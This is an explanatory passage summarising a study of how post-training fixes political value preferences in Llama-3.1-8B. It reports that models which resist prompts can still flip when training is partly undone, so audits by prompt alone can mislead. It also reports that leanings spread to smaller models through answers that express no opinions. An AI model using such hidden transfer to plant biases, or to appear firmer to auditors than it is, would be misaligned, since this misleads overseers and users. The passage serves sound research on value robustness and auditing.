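Two models can give the same answers and still differ in how easily those answers change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by training preferences into a base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0% to 100%. They then trained the models for one or two more rounds, often with a different mix of answers.

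Liu and colleagues then tried to change the models' answers, and recorded the flip rate, which is the share of answers that switched from the side a model favoured to the opposing side. These are the rates for models that favoured the Democratic answers after two rounds:

| Side favoured after the first round | Prompt cites support for the other answer | Prompt orders the other answer | Last round's changes to the weights scaled down | More training on the other side's answers |
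|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Republicans | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The models in the last row had switched sides during training. Prompts changed their answers less than those of any other models, but 59% of their Democratic answers flipped when the researchers partly undid the last round of training. An auditor who used only prompts would conclude that these models had the firmest convictions.

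A prompt can therefore show how a preference stands up to argument or instructions, but not how it will stand up to further training. (Liu and colleagues trained these models on little besides opinion questions, so some may have resisted prompts because they had learned to pay less attention to them.)

The training also shifted the models' answers to survey questions they hadn't seen, in the same direction but by less. Liu and colleagues used the trained models to teach smaller ones, which learned only from the trained models' answers to tasks such as school mathematics problems. Although those answers expressed no opinions, the smaller models picked up the same leanings on politics, education and religion.
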